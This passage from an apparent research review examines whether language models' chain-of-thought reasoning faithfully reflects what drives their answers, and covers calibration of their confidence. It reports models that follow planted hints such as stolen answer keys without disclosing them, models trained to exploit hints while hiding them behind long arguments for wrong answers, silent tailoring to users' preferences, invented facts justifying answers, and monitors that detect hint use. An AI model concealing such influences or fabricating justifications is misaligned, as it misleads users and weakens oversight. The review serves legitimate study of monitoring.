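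The low rates for small models are hard to interpret, though, because a model can follow an altered arrangement only if it carries out the remaining swaps correctly. More than half of the edited runs of the smallest Qwen3 models ended in an arrangement that was neither correct nor the one the edit should have led to. Xin tries to allow for this by counting only problems on which the model's own steps were right up to the edit, and the rate still rises with size. But a model that got those steps right may still get the later swaps wrong, so much of the rise may reflect greater competence at the task rather than greater reliance on the written steps.

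The results for large models are clearer, since they almost never ignored or repaired the altered line. A model could have repaired the error by redoing a single swap, because the correct arrangement was still there one line above. Xin is therefore wrong to say that the models could have recovered only by silently redoing every earlier swap. Following the edit shows that they relied on the latest line, but also that they failed to check it.

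Large models do recover from errors in other settings. In an experiment that Xin describes, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal planted errors in mathematical reasoning and found that larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones. Xin's explanation is that such errors usually conflict with information in the question. The format of Xin's prompt may also have contributed to the difference, because its three worked examples in a fixed layout left no obvious place for the model to flag an error.

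Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also found that written steps mattered more in the larger of their two models, but harder problems didn't always make the steps more important. When they changed activations in Qwen3-1.7B, the share of answers that changed as predicted fell from 68% on problems with two links to 30% on problems with six. In Qwen3-4B, it stayed between 75% and 79%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report that larger models are more faithful, but they define faithfulness differently in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They look for internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. They then remove those features when the model answers directly and measure how much less likely its answer becomes. A high score shows that the two answers rely on similar internal features. That could happen even if the chain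 had no effect on the answer, so the result doesn't help settle the disagreement about written steps.

Studies also disagree about the effect of training. Jia and Mu found unusually low error propagation in a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1: 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. They suggest that its training taught it to check its work. Xin compared Qwen3 models before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, that training changed the rate of following edits by less than three points.

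Neither experiment shows how a reasoning model responds to an error within its long chain of thought. Jia and Mu edited the explanation that the DeepSeek model wrote after it finished thinking, when it had probably already worked out the answer. Xin ran the Qwen3 models with thinking switched off.

### How to test the role of difficulty

Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often a model is right when it writes out its steps. By that measure, Xin's task was easy for the largest Qwen3 model, which solved nearly every problem, yet the model still followed nearly every edit to its steps. Accuracy is also a poor predictor, across tasks, of how often a model carries errors in its steps through to its answer. In Jia and Mu's results, Llama-3.1-8B solved 55% of GSM8K problems and carried through 12% of errors, while Gemma solved 58% of BIG-Bench Hard problems and carried through 41%, or perhaps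 24% based on the human labels.

Whether the model needs the written step may matter more. It could do without the step if it can work out the answer silently or easily redo the step from the question. An experiment could separate these explanations using word problems that differ only in their number of dependent steps. The researcher would first measure how often each model solves them without written working, then change one number in the model's written working. In half of the problems, the researcher would also delete the original number from the question so that the model couldn't use it to correct the error.

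If a model's reliance on its written steps depends on how many there are, errors in the steps should reach the answer more often in longer problems, whether or not the original number still appears. If reliance depends instead on how easily the steps can be checked, deleting that number should make errors reach the answer much more often, even in short problems. Rewording the same steps without changing their meaning would show how many answers change simply because the text was altered.

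Translating a problem into a language the model knows less well can also make it harder, without adding any steps. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) claims in its subtitle that faithfulness rises as a language's resources fall. This would fit the difficulty view if the increase came from the model relying more on the written steps.

The same experiment should include models well above 14 billion parameters, and reasoning models with the error planted in their chain of thought. Comparing large and small models on problems they answer equally accurately without written steps would show whether size has its own effect. If they followed the planted errors equally often, size would matter only because it changes which problems a model can solve without written steps.

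## Whether models say what influenced their answers

Editing a step in a model's written reasoning can show that its answer depends on that reasoning, but it can't reveal influences the reasoning omits. To find these omissions, researchers introduce a known influence and check whether the model mentions it.

### How a hint experiment works

In the earlier example, a model that normally gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is told that a Stanford professor believes the answer is 7. The researcher checks the chain of thought for a mention of the professor only if the model switches to 7. If it answers 21 or any other number, the researcher sets the trial aside, because the answer didn't follow the hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 25%.

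Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they built biases into the prompt, such as a pattern in the answer positions of the worked examples. The biases changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

### Disclosure rates in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, such as one claiming that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are weak evidence about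 current systems.

Anthropic also tried to raise the disclosure rate by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model would report more of its reasoning if it relied on it more. Disclosure rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Some instead wrote long arguments for the wrong answer.

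Young ran a larger version in early 2026, with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The hints led models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the models disclosed the hint in their chains of thought in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. The table shows Young's hints applied to the divisor question, with his disclosure rates for each type of hint as measured by a strict judge and by a looser method.

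| What the hint claims | Switches | Disclosed (strict judge) | Disclosed (looser method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose 7 in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is 7 | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists 7 as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects 7 | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
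| A stolen answer key gives 7 | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young suggests that models report rule-breaking more readily than social pressure. But the stolen-key hint told the model to use the information, while the earlier-conversation hint told it to reason independently, so the models may simply have followed these instructions.

Some of the switches may also be unrelated to the hint, because Young asked each question only once with each hint and once without. A sixth hint, which moved the target option to first place without adding any text, was followed by only 186 switches, which gives a rough estimate of how many happen by chance. If chance alone produced that many for every hint, it would account for 29% of the earlier-conversation cases but only 6% of the stolen-key cases. The model had no influence to disclose in those cases. Removing them could raise the disclosure rate for the earlier-conversation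 hint from 35.5% to about 50%, which would still be the lowest of the five.

Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different judging standard. Another possible reason is that all of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, while some of Anthropic's pointed to right ones.

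In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but mentioned helpful hints less than 2% of the time. If the harmful hints pointed to wrong answers, they would have conflicted with the model's own working and given it a reason to mention them, whereas a correct hint causes no such conflict.

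DeepSeek-R1 also rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so the hint affected how it reasoned even though the model rarely mentioned it in its text. A short chain of thought that ends in a firm answer may therefore be short because something in the prompt had already pointed to that answer.

### What counts as disclosure

The two sets of rates in the table come from the same chains of thought. The looser method first searches for phrases such as "professor believes" and counts any match as disclosure. It passes the remaining chains to a panel of three language models. The strict judge counts a chain only if the model cites the hint in it as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model mentions the professor, writes that it will check the answer for itself, and then arrives at 7 by a faulty division. Only the looser method counts this as disclosure.

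In Young (2026), *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, the two methods disagreed on 885 of the 2,034 professor cases. In 883 of these, only the looser method found disclosure. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the looser method and seventh by the strict one. These results contradict the claim in Young's other paper that the models' rankings are stable across the two methods.

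If disclosure means mentioning the influence, the looser count is the better measure, because a reader who learns that the prompt included a professor's opinion can at least take it into account. But a chain that mentions the professor and then argues for 7 as if independently still misleads the reader about how much the opinion mattered, and only the strict judge penalises that.

The strict judge may also have missed some mentions because it was given at most 8,000 characters of each chain, with the middle cut out of longer ones. Half of the chains from OLMo-3-7B were longer than 3,818 tokens, probably about 15,000 characters. Studies also differ in how they handle doubtful cases. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) instructs its judge to record no disclosure when uncertain, which lowers the disclosure rate. Disclosure rates from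 different studies are therefore hard to compare.

It is also unclear whether a model is more likely to mention a cue that affects it more. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared mentions of an authority's opinion with the opinion's effect, measured by swapping activations inside the network. Across 30 chains, the correlation was almost zero. But only nine of the 30 answers had changed, and among those the correlation was positive but could easily have been due to chance.

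### What reaches the final answer

All these rates are for the chain of thought, which users of the main commercial models can't read. In *Lie to Me*, Young also searched the chains and the final answers separately for words such as "professor" and "grader". Averaged over the 12 models, about 87.5% of the chains contained such a word, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers.

| Model | Hint mentioned in the chain of thought | Hint mentioned in the final answer |
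|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 0.0% |

Young's experiment can't establish his conclusion that models recognise the hint's influence but "systematically suppress" it in their answers. He told every model to give its final answer as a single letter, which left no room to mention the hint. The 0% for gpt-oss-120b may mean only that it followed the instructions, and the models with high rates in the last column probably added explanations that Young hadn't asked for. The word search behind the 87.5% figure also counts chains that mention a hint only to dismiss it, so the figure doesn't measure how often models admitted relying on the hint.

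The gap still matters to a user who sees only the answer. If the answer leaves out the professor, for whatever reason, the user can't tell whether the model wrote about him before replying "7". A summary of the hidden thinking may or may not mention him. Young's results don't cover these cases, because he read the full chains of open models.

To test for suppression, a researcher could ask the model for the letter and a short explanation, then compare the explanation with the chain of thought. If the chain of thought relied on the professor but the explanation gave only mathematical reasons, that would be much better evidence that the model leaves influences out of its answers even when they appear in its reasoning.

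### Influences that arrive through tools

AI assistants increasingly look things up in a user's emails, notes and files, which may influence an answer even if the user never mentions them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using FACE-Eval, a set of 5,100 prompts. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model sees evidence that the user is liberal or conservative, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. The researchers put the same text in the user's message in some prompts and in the result of a tool call in others.

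They count a chain as disclosing the influence only if it records a decision to tailor the answer. They also calculate how often an answer follows the user's preference without any such record:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose chains record the decision)

If half of all answers follow the preference, and 60% of those have chains that record the decision, then one answer in five (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2) follows the preference with no record of the decision in its chain.

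All 15 open models in the study, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Failure to notice the preference probably doesn't explain this, since the 11 models that took a separate test identified it more than 80% of the time.

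However, it is hard to know how many of these answers the evidence influenced. Each preference has two sides, so a model that picked one at random would match the user's about half the time. The actual rates were between 43% and 58%, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues included only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence, so the evidence may well have prompted it to take one. But some answers may have matched the user's preference by chance, in which case there was no decision to follow that preference for the chain to record.

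They also tested whether more thinking increases disclosure. Going from medium to high effort made gpt-oss-120b's chains about six times longer and reduced silent adoption by 5 to 12 percentage points. The model followed the user's preference about as often at high effort but recorded the decision more often. The reduction may be partly because longer chains give the judge more chances to find a sentence that counts as disclosure. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change, but its chains grew by at most half. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also reports that models mention hints much more often with larger token budgets.

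Telling the models to name the source of every piece of information narrowed the gap in silent adoption between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mainly because they silently adopted preferences in the user's message more often.

Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to read the transcripts and judge how much each answer was shaped to suit the user. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Showing it the chain of thought as well as the answer improved its score by less than 0.02, and for evidence from tools, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

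### Hints that need no written working

A model can use a hint such as "the professor believes the answer is 7" in a single forward pass, without writing about it. Its failure to mention the hint may therefore be weak evidence about how it behaves on tasks that require written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) and tested it with 131 hints of varying difficulty.

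METR first measured the probability a model gave to the hinted answer when the model couldn't write out any reasoning. METR called a hint trivial if this probability was at least 99%, and classed it as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1% or less. All three hints METR copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model tested. One of the more complex hints was a programmer's note giving the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the hinted answer was 4,056.

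METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers that were impractical to guess, and kept only those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts without a hint. A correct answer was therefore very strong evidence that the model had used the hint, which avoids the problem of chance switches in Young's study. METR examined 21,272 responses to hints that required written reasoning. Only three had a chain of thought that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the hint.

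METR's standard is easier to meet than Anthropic's because a chain of thought can pass without acknowledging the hint. For example, if the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream, then works out 16 and 23, the chain passes because it shows the calculation. When METR required acknowledgment of the hint, the models weren't reliable even with complex hints. METR's results support the view that a model shows its steps when it needs to write them down, but not that it will also disclose where the idea came from.

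The researchers also had to use what they call a "rather unnatural" prompt to make the models use the hints. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time. The prompt may also have made the models more likely to mention the hints.

METR then asked OpenAI's o3 to detect hint use from the problem, the chain and the answer, without showing it the hint. It caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged about 4% of the responses in which the model had no hint. It did almost as well on trivial hints, which the chains often failed to mention. GPT-5.6-Luna did far worse on the FACE-Eval transcripts, probably because the tasks are so different. A correct answer to a very hard mathematics problem is suspicious without a proper solution, but an opinion doesn't stand out just because it matches the user's.

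Emmons and colleagues also tested the argument about necessary reasoning in 2025, and their paper's title states that models struggle to evade monitors when a chain of thought is necessary. Anthropic's finding that models disclosed hints less often on harder questions doesn't contradict this, because the hints were still simple enough to use without writing out any reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues more broadly that the hint test wrongly treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since no written explanation can cover everything a network does in parallel. On questions that require combining several facts, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models.

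This is a good reason not to treat silence about a hint as proof that the reasoning was for show. People also leave out causes when they explain their choices, but leaving out the decisive one can badly mislead a listener. If a model answers 7 because of the professor and its chain of thought gives only a faulty division, a reader would expect correcting the division to change the answer, and it might not.

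### Contradictions without a planted hint

Hints are artificial, and a model might behave differently when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unreported influences on models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Unless the two are equal, exactly one answer should be yes. If a model regularly answers yes to both and gives reasons for each, something other than the facts it cites may be affecting its answers.

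The researchers wrote 7,400 pairs of questions on topics such as the areas of places and the lengths of books, and had each model answer every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and the error went in the same direction as that lean. In the March 2025 version of the paper, 16.3% of pairs met these conditions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

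In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes in all 25 attempts at one version of the question and in 23 of 25 when the question was reversed. It gave different dates for *Puratchikkaaran* to fit each answer. The researchers found that it didn't know the real date.

The model may have been biased towards answering yes and made up a date to justify that answer. But Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording could instead affect which facts a model recalls, and that those facts could lead to the answer. In that case, the text would correctly show how the model got from the date to its answer, even though the date was wrong. The researchers favour the first explanation, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began. As with other early probe readings, detecting this bias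 doesn't show that the model had already decided on its answer.

The figure of 16.3% also covers different kinds of failure. The researchers read a sample of the contradictory pairs. In 84% of the sampled pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, the model reasoned identically about both versions of the question but failed to reverse its yes-or-no answer. Its reasoning and answer didn't match, but it hadn't necessarily changed any facts to suit the answer. ChatGPT-4o did change facts in 92% of its sampled pairs.

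Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens reduced its rate of contradictory answer pairs from 16.3% to 3.2%, but with a budget of 64,000 tokens the rate rose again to about 7.4%. On some questions, the model declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget but invented reasons for a yes or a no with the larger one. This explains at most part of the increase, because only 104 of the 551 contradictory pairs at the larger budget included a question that the model had failed to answer definitely at least once at the smaller one.

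## Whether longer thinking makes confidence more accurate

Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented reasons when it had a larger thinking budget, which suggests that more thinking can make a model less cautious. Researchers disagree about whether longer thinking generally makes a model's confidence more or less accurate, partly because they measure confidence in different ways.

### How researchers score confidence

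Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives the probability that each answer is right. It is 95% confident in 60 of the answers, but only 45 of those (75%) are right, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. It is 60% confident in the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages these gaps, with each gap counting in proportion to the number of answers behind it:

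ECE = 60/100 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 40/100 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of zero. Models give many different probabilities, so researchers usually sort answers into ten bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model above got 69 answers right, so if it had given every answer 69% confidence, its ECE would have been zero. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and they measure it with AUROC, the 0.5-to-1 scale Cox and colleagues used to score their probes. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Giving every answer 69% confidence would score 0.5, and the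 original model scores 0.58. A model that gave every right answer 30% confidence and every wrong answer 20% would score 1, despite being badly calibrated.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.95², or about 0.90, while a right one adds only 0.0025. The model that always gives 69% confidence scores 0.214, slightly better than the original model's 0.233, because the original model's overconfidence raises its score more than its weak discrimination lowers it.

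ECE can also improve without any change in confidence. A model that always reports 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.55 if it answers 40% of questions correctly and 0.05 if it answers 90% correctly. If thinking raises its accuracy by that much, the model becomes much better calibrated but no better at recognising its mistakes.

### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers have at least three ways to measure how confident a model is that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. They can ask the model for a percentage, which is its stated confidence. They can read the probability the network gave to the token "21" when writing its answer. Or they can ask the same question ten times and count how many answers are 21. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups repeated answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups.

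These measures can disagree. If the chain of thought ends with "so the answer is 7", the next answer token is almost certain to be 7, whether or not 7 is right. Agreement between repeated answers will be high if the model makes the same mistake every time, a danger described in the title of *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three automatic measures of confidence to the same chains, and the results depended mainly on which measure was used.

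When a model is asked for its confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that before thinking, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the question, while afterwards it can judge the particular answer it reached. If it solves a question in half of its attempts, its confidence should be 50% beforehand and close to zero after an attempt that went wrong. A change in confidence while the model thinks is therefore not by itself a sign of poor calibration.

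### Evidence that longer thinking helps

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked through a question, considered how sure it was and chose one of ten confidence levels. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model's confidence was more accurate than the chat model's on every measure.

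More accurate answers can't fully explain why the reasoning model's confidence is better calibrated. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B, was right 72% of the time, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was right 73% of the time. The chat model's expected calibration error was 0.129 and the reasoning model's was 0.042 (lower is better). The chat model gave 85% or 95% confidence to more than four-fifths of its answers. The reasoning model used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%.

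In the three exceptions, the chat model had the better AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues noticed that chat models tended to choose 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to pick the nearest one. The models could therefore detect some of their mistakes from the options.

The models in most of these pairs differ in training as well as in how long they think. Yoon and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off, which would be a cleaner comparison. But in at least one version of the paper, the main results for Qwen3 with thinking are identical in every column to those for a different model, QwQ. This looks like a copying error, and it puts six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.

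The researchers also used forced answering at points along the chains, asking for a confidence level with each answer. In one chain, the model correctly named the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes every time. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. So text written after the answer has settled can still affect confidence, as Scalena and colleagues suspected.

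The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their chains of thought progressed, while the chat models did not. When Yoon and colleagues removed the exploration and backtracking from the reasoning, calibration became significantly worse. Some of that decline may have come from showing the models unusual text. But chat models became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of reasoning with exploration and backtracking, which suggests that exploring alternatives does help.

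In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how long a single model, a 32-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, reasoned before answering. They cut off its reasoning at a set budget, and if it would have stopped sooner, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The table shows some of their results on 270 questions.

| Method | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC |
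|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 220 tokens | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy of ten direct answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

On the factual questions, thinking hardly changed accuracy, but it made the model's stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is some of the best evidence that thinking can affect confidence directly, not only by producing better answers.

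Podolak and Verma describe the improvement as better calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the model's confidence still averaged about 80% when it was wrong, compared with about 95% when it was right. A user could have ranked its answers fairly well by confidence, but one who took the percentages literally would have trusted many wrong answers.

They conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty and has to write out alternatives to form one. As support, they gave the chain of thought to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which detected wrong answers almost as well as the first model's stated confidence did. But the last row of the table is evidence against this conclusion. The ten direct answers disagreed more on questions the model was likely to get wrong, so the network contained information about its uncertainty before it wrote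 any reasoning. It apparently couldn't turn that information into a useful percentage.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods instead of budgets. It tests a chat model, a version trained on another model's reasoning chains (distillation), and that distilled version after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The results below are for 32-billion-parameter models on AIME competition mathematics and SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The last column also includes a second factual set, FreshQA.

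| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | Factual questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 9.7% | 0.752 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| After distillation | 65.7% | 0.240 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 76 |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 63 |

Distillation seems to have improved calibration on AIME mainly by raising accuracy. If the models were overconfident at every level, average confidence was about 85% for the chat model and 90% for the distilled model, so confidence barely changed while accuracy caught up with it. After reinforcement learning, the final model was better calibrated than the distilled one despite being less accurate, so its average confidence must have been no higher than about 70%.

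On factual questions, the models trained to reason almost stopped saying "I don't know" but were hardly more accurate. Zeng and colleagues calculated calibration only on the questions each model attempted, so the chat model's expected calibration error (ECE) excludes thousands of questions it declined. Declining also expresses uncertainty, which ECE doesn't measure. Among the much larger DeepSeek models, the reasoning model was better calibrated than the chat model on both sets of factual questions.

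Some questions have more than one answer, and a model must judge whether it has found them all. For example, three sets of numbers from 1 to 5 add up to 5: {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. A model that lists two of them and is 95% sure that the list is complete is overconfident, even though both are correct. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on larger puzzles of this kind and on timetabling problems, and compared their confidence with the share of solutions they found.

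On the timetabling problems, chat models writing short chains had expected calibration errors (ECEs) above 0.78. Reasoning models writing long chains had ECEs at least 0.18 lower, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored below 0.10. But Qwen3-8B, even with thinking on, found only 10% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 0.77, which implies an average confidence of about 87%. When Guan and colleagues stopped long chains after different numbers of reflection steps, the chains stopped later gave more complete lists and lower confidence.

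### When more thinking didn't help

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is the study that argues most directly against longer thinking, but it tests how well models judge scientists' confidence, not whether the models' own confidence is accurate. It used statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label their claims with a level of confidence. The researchers hid the labels and asked models to choose between "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". As they increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget, the model overestimated the scientists' confidence more, and beyond a modest budget it became less accurate at choosing the label.

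This experiment doesn't measure a model's confidence in its own answers. A model could answer "very high" while being only 40% sure that the label is correct. The result does suggest that longer thinking can lead a model to treat uncertain science as settled, which is a problem for people who ask it about climate or health. Lacombe and colleagues also found that search raised the best accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, but the labels appear in the published reports, so the models may have looked them up.

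Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a model commits to an early guess and then grows more confident as it writes text supporting that guess. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model, on 47 trick questions, with prompts ranging from a request for no reasoning to a request for a thorough check of several methods. The average confidence in this table is the sum of their reported accuracy and confidence gap.

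| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 49 points |
| Light | 73% | 98% | 25 points |
| Medium | 65% | 99% | 34 points |
| Heavy | 74% | 98% | 25 points |

Confidence was already close to its maximum without reasoning and rose only slightly with it. Accuracy rose far more, so the model was about half as overconfident with heavy reasoning as with none. The paper's claim that reasoning can worsen calibration is based on its ECE figures, which rise from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with light reasoning, then fall to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. These figures can't come from the same replies as the table, because ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy.

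Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge other serious limits. Only 42% of replies contained a usable answer and confidence, and uncertain replies may have been more likely to be unusable. They tested a larger model only without reasoning. Their idea that a model can lock in a wrong guess remains plausible. In one example, the model got a logic question wrong with complete confidence, both without reasoning and with light reasoning. But their data are too weak to show that longer thinking usually has this effect.

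In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that thinking doesn't always help. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. Each model had to give an estimate and a range that it was 95% sure contained the true figure. For the nine models that could think, the researchers varied the amount of thinking effort.

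A well-calibrated model's 95% ranges should contain the truth 95% of the time. Across all the models and effort levels, the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. More effort made the ranges slightly wider, but the change in how often they contained the truth was too small to distinguish from chance. Longer thinking can't supply a health statistic that a model never learned, though it could in principle lead the model to give a wider range.

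Unanswered questions complicate the comparison between effort levels. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of questions at low effort, mostly because it used up its 2,000-token budget before answering, but it answered all of them at high effort. The low-effort results therefore cover a small and probably easier set of questions. Hobor and colleagues could correct most of the overconfidence afterwards by using questions with known answers to calculate how much to widen each model's ranges.

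### The same chain can improve one measure and worsen another

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested four ordinary models on four sets of questions about images, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The table shows how many of the models had a lower ECE when they reasoned. To measure self-reported confidence, the researchers asked a model whether it was confident in its answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

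| Confidence measure | Mathematics | Expert exams | General knowledge | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Self-reported confidence | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Agreement over ten answers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Token probability became less useful because a model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning. In the paper's example, a model judged an object to be 3 inches long when the right answer was 2. The probability of "3 inches" rose sharply as the reasoning approached that conclusion and ended higher than when the model answered directly. A high token probability after reasoning shows that the answer fits the preceding reasoning, which may be wrong.

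To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues blanked out every mention of the model's answer in its reasoning on general-knowledge questions, then recalculated the probability of the same answer. They scored how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random order and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is strong evidence that repeating the answer inflates its probability, at least on general-knowledge questions. On mathematics questions, blanking out random tokens made the ranking much worse, so the effect is harder to isolate there.

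Reasoning made self-reported confidence better calibrated for all four models on the mathematics and expert questions, but for none on general knowledge, where it also made them all less accurate. This fits the broader finding in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) that accuracy and calibration are strongly related in reasoning models.

Agreement among repeated answers improved everywhere, but measuring it requires the model to think through the same question ten times. It also can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

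### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Confidence measure | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Mostly reasoning models against chat models | Stated confidence | Better calibration and usually better discrimination |
| Zeng and colleagues | Stages of training | Stated confidence | Better on reasoning questions, mixed on facts |
| Guan and colleagues | Reasoning models against chat models | Stated confidence in a set of answers | Less overconfident |
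| Podolak and Verma | One model with different forced budgets | Stated confidence | Much better discrimination |
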